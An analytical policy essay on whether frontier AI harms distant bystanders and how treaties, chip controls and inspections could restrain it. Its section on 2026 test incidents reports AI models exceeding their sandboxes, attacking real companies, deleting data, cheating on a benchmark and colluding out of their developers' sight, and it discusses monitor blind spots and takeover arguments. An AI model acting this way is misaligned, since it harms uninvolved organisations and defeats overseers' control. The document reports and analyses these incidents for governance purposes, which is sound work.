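For distant bystanders, the biggest gap in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it doesn't limit how many weapons the five recognised nuclear powers may have. The United States and Russia hold most of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A war between them could starve people in countries that had no part in it, since smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. The treaty does make it less likely that a new country will threaten everyone else, and its negotiators accepted the inequality because the five powers would not have signed anything else.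 *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would avoid this inequality by banning every party from developing superintelligence. It also goes further than the nuclear treaty by requiring members to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to prevent development in countries outside it.

### A world owner for atomic energy

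Proposals to take dangerous technologies out of national control predate the atomic bomb. At a disarmament conference in 1932, France proposed putting civil aviation under international control because airliners could be turned into bombers. Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, one of three books that Chesterman (2025) reviews in an essay on governing AI, follows such plans from aircraft to atomic energy.

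The most ambitious plan came from an American committee in March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired it, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its technical advisers. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. Their report argued that inspection alone would fail if every nation could run its own enrichment plants and reactors, because each nation would then be close to building a bomb, and inspectors would have to judge the intentions of people doing almost exactly what the rules allowed.

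The advisers therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium supplies and carry out all dangerous work itself. Nations could run only safer activities, such as research with small reactors, under its licence. Compliance would be easy to check, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant that did not belong to the authority would be illegal whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and could respond using the plants on theirs.

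President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country should be able to veto it. Under his version, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards.

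Neither side could accept the order of steps the other proposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors and stop its own bomb project while the United States kept its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to give up its advantage in return for a promise. Stalin also had reason to distrust an authority in which America's allies would have a majority and he could not veto punishments. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their opposition in the Security Council stopped it, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

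Historians disagree about whether a softer American offer could have succeeded. Acheson and Lilienthal thought that Baruch's stand on the veto and punishment doomed the plan. But Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone had made an offer, and he had spies inside the American project. A more generous plan would still have asked him to give up that effort. The timing was also less favourable than it looked, because the American monopoly on a new weapon gave the Soviet Union the strongest reason to catch up before agreeing to anything.

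International ownership of nuclear material survives in limited forms. Under its 1957 founding treaty, Euratom, the European nuclear community, legally owns the civilian plutonium and enriched uranium in its member states, but the companies that hold it may use it much as if they owned it. The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which countries can buy if their suppliers cut them off. In both cases, states accepted international ownership only where they gave up little.

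### Do treaties work in general?

A few famous cases could mislead, because people remember the Montreal Protocol and forget treaties that changed nothing. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) tried to assess the evidence as a whole in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Steven Hoffman recounts on the Democracy Without Borders website that, over ten years, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

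Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not, and some may even have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. The treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through the slower process of being put into law.

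The researchers also compared treaty features that negotiators could change. Only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, recommends considering such mechanisms in other fields.

The review draws on 224 studies, fewer than one for every thousand treaties, and they cover only treaties whose effects someone had found a way to measure. *Lessons for COP30* describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist. Catastrophes are especially hard to study this way. If a treaty lowered the yearly chance of a nuclear war from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a researcher looking at the past fifty years could not tell, because fifty years without a nuclear war is consistent with either figure.

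Measurement has caused disagreement about human rights treaties in particular. In work published before the review, the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors have become stricter over time, so a government that treats its people slightly better may still receive a worse score. After he adjusted for this, countries that had ratified the treaties tended to have better records. Governments may also have begun counting child labour more carefully after they joined, which could explain its apparent rise, although nobody has shown that this happened.

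The finding about enforcement is the most relevant to pathogens and AI, and it fits the ozone treaty well, but it does not show that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work. Governments tend to accept enforcement where they already expect to comply, or where violations are easy to see and punish, as when a country raises a tariff and its trading partners raise theirs in return. Where states fear the obligation itself, tougher penalties may keep them from joining. Baruch's plan, which had the strongest enforcement of any arrangement described here, never came into force.

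## Does frontier AI endanger people far from where it is built?

Engineered pathogens could reach people in any country because they spread from host to host. Whether frontier AI belongs in the same class depends on how far its harms spread, and many hardly spread at all. If an employer uses a hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants, the people harmed live where the employer recruits, and their government can ban the tool even if its makers are based abroad. A new datacentre may raise electricity prices nearby, but residents can vote out the officials who approved it. Local rules can deal with harms like these, because a country that tolerates them does little damage to people elsewhere.

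Some harms from frontier AI cross borders. Someone in one country can use a model built in a second to break into computers in a third, or to get help with a biological weapon. The harm would be global if a system far more capable than people pursued its own goals and nobody could stop it. The argument about distant bystanders covers only these harms, and the evidence for them is uneven. Criminals and spies already use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests, and nobody is known to have built a system capable of causing that global harm.

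### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 four companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI was the first to do so, on 21 July. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models then breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The two models had been helping each other through an internal messaging board without OpenAI's knowledge.

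Meta's and Google's models hacked other companies without having to break out first. Irregular, a contractor, had mistakenly left a Meta model connected to the internet, and the model exploited a security flaw at another company, Gold reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

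Anthropic published the most detailed account, covering four incidents, in September 2026. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine and told it that it had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 found that it did have access. It registered an account with PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.

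Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited its record to make it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent.

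These incidents put strangers at risk even though no customer had asked for an attack and no criminal was involved. The victims had no say in how the companies ran their tests, and the models could reach them over the internet wherever they were. But the harm was small. The Claude models were doing hacking exercises without the safeguards used in the public versions, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

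### Attacks by people

The larger danger today comes from people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine free hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use one of these hacking programs, Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

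Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a group it links to Russian espionage used Claude, an American model, to run much of its work against more than 20 organisations in Ukraine, the rest of Europe, the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency. People in that country could not have protected themselves by voting for stricter AI rules at home.

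The models are also improving quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for them to attack. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the best-defended network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and had not planted any weaknesses in the network.

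These attacks reach distant people, but they have rarely killed anyone so far. After a ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company in 2024, a hospital found that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. That attack had no known connection with AI. The NCSC has seen AI-assisted attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses, and it believes ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. A country can therefore protect itself from much of this danger without anyone else's agreement, which it could not do against a new biological virus.

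A self-spreading attack would be closer to a pathogen. In 2017 Russian military hackers aimed a destructive program called NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, warns that personal AI agents linked by email and messaging apps have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. A worm built from AI agents could look for new weaknesses as it spread, but nobody has reported such an outbreak.

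### Help with biological weapons

Most early studies found that AI gave people little help with biological weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 helped only slightly more than ordinary internet access, and the difference could have been due to chance. An exercise at RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

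Newer models do much better on computer-based tasks. In one study in the review, novices who used them were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study appears to be *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. The groups were small, and none of the tasks involved handling living cells.

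The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

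The AI group did get further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true effect could have been anywhere from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models tested are also more than a year old, and companies will always have replaced the models by the time a trial this long has results.

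The main evidence about current models comes from their developers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) concludes that Claude Fable 5, released in June, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find elsewhere. In September Anthropic judged, though not with certainty, that Fable 5's successor could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. Some known weapons, such as anthrax, do not pass from person to person and so mainly threaten people near the attack, whereas a new pathogen designed to spread would threaten everyone. AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate their models' power and to play down the danger, so outside tests would be more convincing.

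Anthropic has also found scientists using Claude for work that could make pathogens more dangerous. In May 2026 its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The researchers would have received Claude's help through a service that disguised its users' locations, because Anthropic does not sell to their region. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the service's operator was back within days and later used other companies' more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers meant harm, since the same work could lead to vaccines. But the case shows that one company's refusal achieves little when its users can turn to another supplier.

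### How AI models cross borders

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. If a developer publishes them, the model is "open-weight", and anyone can download and run it. The American company Reflection AI released such a model in November. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the model at 501 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model takes expensive chips, but people can rent them.

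A developer cannot recall an open model once others have copied it, or control how they use it. The open model Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, but its users can retrain it to refuse fewer. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Companies that keep their weights private can block users and improve their filters after release. With an open model, the main protection is that it isn't capable of doing much harm. In a small trial, Reflection AI found that neither Beam nor the Chinese model Kimi K3 gave novices material help with biology.

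Open models may soon gain abilities that first appear in private ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, cites an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best private ones by four months. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a private model and the gap held, governments would have about four months to prepare before anyone could download a model with a similar ability. They might have longer if developers kept that ability out of their open models, for example by leaving some biology out of the training data.

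Developers can also copy a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to teach a small Meta model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but competitors can also distil them covertly. Anthropic's September report describes only one case of misuse of its most capable models, and that case was illicit distillation. A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, and it may lack the original's safeguards.

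A country that restricts its own datacentres can still be exposed to AI abilities first developed abroad. Controls on chips would slow the training of new models, but they would not remove the models already on people's computers.

### Would anyone be able to control a superhuman system?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claim about distant harm in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that every person on Earth will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, meaning a system that can outthink humanity as a whole. No current AI can do that.

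Their case begins with how developers make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict what the model will do in a new situation. Training a model to succeed also tends to produce a system that acts as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win.

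Yudkowsky and Soares expect these goals to differ from the ones developers intended. Evolution, for example, favoured people who survived and had children, but people ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep people alive, and they believe it could defeat humanity by inventing technologies nobody had foreseen. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first serious failure here could kill everyone. Yudkowsky adds in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the latest models can usually tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test proves less than it seems to.

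Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, accepts that the danger is serious but finds certainty of doom unjustified. Kraus argues that, unlike evolution, AI training has engineers who can pause it, run tests and change course. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee power, since better security might keep a hostile system from copying itself or reaching a biology laboratory, and other AI systems could monitor it. Kraus also doubts that there will be a sharp break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to kill everyone. Without one, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe.

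Other critics doubt that people will lose control of AI. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person, because they can inspect it, rerun it thousands of times and directly change its internal workings. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for people to stay in charge, and they would prioritize resilience over limits on who may build it.

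The break-ins of 2026 are relevant to this dispute but do not settle it. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that its models would behave so badly. Anthropic also found in tests that monitors reading a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. This weakens Kraus's suggestion that AI systems could watch one another. But Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the models pursued the tasks they had been given instead of goals of their own. The newer models also behaved better, as the critics would predict. In September Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low.

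Most of this disagreement is about how likely a loss of control is. Few critics argue that a hostile superintelligence would endanger only the country where it was built. The premise that it could harm distant bystanders is therefore sound, but such a system may never exist, and informed people's estimates of the danger range from negligible to near certain.

### How closely does AI resemble a pathogen?

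| | Engineered pathogen | AI used for attacks | Superhuman AI out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of harm | Worldwide, if it spreads between people | Any connected computer, or as far as a weapon spreads | Worldwide |
| People able to cause it | Those with laboratory skills and materials | Many for cyberattacks, far fewer for biological weapons | A few companies with enough chips, for now |
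| Visibility of inputs | Low, apart from orders to DNA suppliers | Low once someone has published the weights | High while training needs huge datacentres |
| Benefits lost through restriction | Some vaccine and disease research | Some medical and security research | Possibly advances in every field that uses AI |
| Expert agreement on the danger | Wide on how it would happen, less on how likely it is | Wide for cyberattacks, less for biology | Little |
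| Exposure of the builder's own country | High, though most deaths may be abroad | Often low, since attackers choose their targets | Total, if the warnings are right |

Many people could use AI for attacks, just as many could misuse a pathogen, but most AI attacks so far have been much less deadly. Like a pathogen, a superhuman AI system could harm people across the world, but only a few large developers could build one. The dangers of AI and pathogens overlap most when AI helps someone make a pathogen. In that case, rules on DNA suppliers would also protect people against misused AI, because an attacker with good advice from AI still needs the DNA.

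The benefits lost through restriction are easier to see for AI than for the most dangerous virus experiments. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August it cut the number of diverted questions by about 85 per cent. But it still diverted those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and conceded that scientists therefore could not yet use the model for professional biology research or drug development. A worldwide ban on more capable systems would take away much larger benefits, including from people with untreated diseases.

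Experts disagree about how dangerous engineered pathogens and AI are, though the available surveys are old. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with a strong forecasting record for the chance that each danger would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The specialists' median answers were 3 per cent for engineered pathogens and 12 per cent for AI, while the forecasters' were 0.8 and 2.1 per cent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording.

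The evidence on AI and pandemics differs more than those forecasts do, since only pandemics have a record of deaths. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

### Why a government might endanger its own people

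If a superhuman AI would kill everyone, the government of the country building it would have a selfish reason to stop, but rivalry can outweigh that reason.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its care, and the fastest team wins. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the care the winner took, and if it is unsafe, every team loses everything.

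The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team would mind a rival's success. At 0, a team is equally happy whoever builds a safe AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as the disaster. If two teams know each other's skill, the leader takes care equal to its lead in skill divided by the enmity, up to 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the other team would abandon all precautions to win, so the leader must lower its care level to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, the rival minds losing less and will take fewer risks to overtake the leader. The leader can then raise its care level to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader can take every precaution.

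More competitors make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill varies evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Knowing the teams' skill levels can also raise the risk, because a team that discovers a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. If the two teams know nobody's skill, including their own, the chance is 50 per cent.

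Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023) later qualified that last result by studying races in which a small lead makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it. They found that openness about capabilities usually lowers the risk, because some rivals learn that the gap between them is too wide for racing to be worthwhile. Openness raises the risk when even a tiny lead is decisive. Neither model shows how real governments will behave, since both assume that states know how much safety they are trading for speed.

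Governments also disagree about that trade. One that puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent may choose to race even if a more pessimistic government would stop. As in the unilateralist's curse, the more optimistic government then decides for everyone. Even a pessimistic government may doubt that stopping would help, because it would lose the race and still be exposed to the risk from its rival's project.

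Companies face the same pressure, and a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down but keep building while its rivals do. In September Anthropic called its incidents serious and supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it described as improvements on its earlier models.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that governments could escape from such a race more easily than it seems. If the winner would probably lose control of its own system, neither government would gain by cheating on an agreement to stop. Each would prefer that nobody build the system, and would build it only for fear that the other would. Reliable inspection could then matter more than punishment. But this works only if both governments believe the danger is real. A government that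 expects to keep control of its AI might still break the agreement to win the race.

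## Who could control the computing power behind frontier AI?

Building a frontier AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds, but computing power comes from specialised chips that fill warehouse-sized buildings and can use as much electricity as a city. Most proposals for restraining frontier AI therefore start with the chips.

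*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for governing AI through computing power. Governments can detect large training runs, because the data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. They can keep chips from particular buyers through export controls and licences. They can also measure compute by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. But manufacturers can build locks into chips, which nobody can do with uranium. Many phones already refuse to run unapproved software, and an AI chip could similarly stop working if its owner moved it or let its licence lapse.

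### Who makes the chips

Companies in four countries do the hardest parts of making a frontier AI chip. An American firm such as Nvidia designs it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. TSMC then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, most of which come from South Korea.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies carry out the manufacturing stages. In the table below, Nvidia's share comes from *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a research note by the bank MUFG, and the ownership figure comes from the research group Epoch AI.

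| Stage | Main companies | Home country | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands | The only maker |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan | Almost all production |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (the first two), United States | The only three makers |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC | Taiwan | No rival of comparable scale |
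| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD and Amazon | United States | Nvidia has over 80 per cent of the market |
| Ownership of finished chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71 per cent of world AI compute at the end of 2025 |

Several of these stages are chokepoints, controlled by so few companies that those companies could deny chips to everyone else. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each item under the nuclear supplier countries' export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

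Packaging and memory make better chokepoints than processors. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of packaging and memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. Limiting packaging or memory would therefore affect almost only AI, whereas limiting advanced processors would also affect phones and ordinary computers.

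No country controls the whole supply chain. The United States can put pressure on ASML and TSMC because both depend on American technology, but it could not quickly replace either of them. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could in principle cut off American AI companies, but both rely on the United States for defence and would risk a great deal by threatening to do so.

### Where the chips are

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world.

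China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

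These figures show how much computing a country could do, but not how its chips are used. Companies also use AI chips to choose adverts and recommend videos, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. An inspector looking for large training runs in the United States could therefore start with the records of a few cloud companies, but would still have to find out what each customer was using the chips for.

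### American export controls

The simplest form of control needs only one government. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rules also bind foreign companies that rely on American technology. The government enforces them by refusing licences and fining or prosecuting violators.

One government can also change its policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and in January officials began to consider export applications case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the new rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

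A limit on chip exports also doesn't cover chips that stay outside China, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can rent computing power in datacentres abroad. The US government has sought to restrict cloud services that offer this access, according to Ansari.

Smuggling weakens the controls further. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025. This unit counts each chip by how many Nvidia H100s would match its speed. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI compute. The evidence includes sale contracts, interviews and photographs that journalists have gathered inside China. It also includes customs records for 2024–25, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Such a gap can have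 innocent causes, but it is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

Better checks could reduce the losses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes ways to establish where exported chips are, who has them and what they are doing. For example, an official could compare a buyer's declared purpose with its line of business, or audit how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer. These methods would detect violations but not prevent them. They would also give governments practice with tools that a later treaty might need.

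The controls have helped to keep most of the world's AI chips out of China, which limits how many large projects Chinese companies can run at once. But *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from a largely Chinese group, argues that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may cause the countries that impose them to lose their lead. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as incredibly inventive despite having much less computing power. Both points are fair when applied to the spread of AI models.

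Export controls don't restrain American developers, who have access to most of the world's AI compute. This is the biggest gap for distant bystanders. A resident of Lagos gets some protection from them against a system built in Shanghai, but none against one built in Texas. The United States could restrain its own companies, but it fears that China would then overtake it.

### A deal between the United States and China

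If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If China stopped as well but nobody restrained other countries, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they suggest that China's participation would add much more time than an American pause alone would provide.

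Such a deal would bind two governments and the companies under them, and each government would have to be sure that the other was complying. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States would pause even if the risks became intolerable, because China might continue.

Governments could get much of that assurance without inventing anything, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers. Inspectors would work inside AI companies and datacentres, as they already do in banks and nuclear power stations. They could question employees, examine the hardware and use AI agents to search company records for signs of a forbidden project. The article compares hiding a large training run from these inspectors to taking off in a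 plane without the air-traffic controller noticing.

Inspectors can monitor only the computing sites they know about. In a discussion of the article on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that classified sites would be closed to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving them up. Another replied that governments could track chips closely enough to know that no secret site held many of them. Effective inspection therefore depends on whether the two countries can account for nearly all their chips, including those that smugglers or armies have acquired.

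Some preparation could start before any deal. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the US use its existing talks with China to prepare verification methods. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports disagreement over whether those talks should aim for limits on AI or only for ways to manage a crisis.

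An agreement between the United States and China fits Barrett's theory of treaties, because if either country left, the other would immediately lose its reason to stay. The agreement wouldn't bind the countries that hold the remaining 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, but the United States already has leverage over most of their suppliers, and China could agree not to sell them its own chips. If the United States and China chose to use that leverage, their agreement would begin to govern those countries too.

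### A club for countries with approved rules

A gentler way to use the same leverage is to offer chips as a reward. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips.

Certification would begin with national laws requiring companies to report large training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that each country's system met common standards. It would also share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA helps countries use nuclear power. To stop members from passing chips on, every chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks.

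Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) had proposed a similar scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their agency would also certify countries instead of companies, as international bodies already do for aviation safety. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

Like the ozone treaty, both schemes rely on trade limits that cost outsiders more as more countries join. Neither needs an authority that can overrule governments, because each binds any country that wants chips or access to markets enough to accept the conditions.

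That incentive is weakest for the countries that matter most. China makes its own chips and owns many foreign ones, so it might prefer to stay out. The United States hosts most of the datacentres and designs most of the chips, so it is hard to see who would refuse to supply it if its own regulation lapsed. If the club's standards are too lax, companies could also build something dangerous even though every member country holds a certificate.

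An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have a harder job in one respect, because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to make a dangerous AI, whereas nuclear inspectors know how much missing material to look for. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. His proposals assume that frontier AI will keep needing ever larger datacentres, and he accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers found another way to build it.

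### A treaty for every country

MIRI's draft treaty would stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². They would also ban more than 10²³ operations of further training on existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have stopped companies from repeating work they had already done. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins and because models trained within the limit will become more capable over time.

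The treaty would also require members to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden run would be impractical on a group that small. Factories would track new chips until the chips reached a declared site, and any factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making them.

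Members would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make up for missing chips. They would interview scientists, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, although many more people could contribute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including search warrants, whistleblowers and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

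Every country would be asked to join, but the executive council would start with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any action. A laboratory in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but Brazil would have no vote on the council. The council could add members later. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

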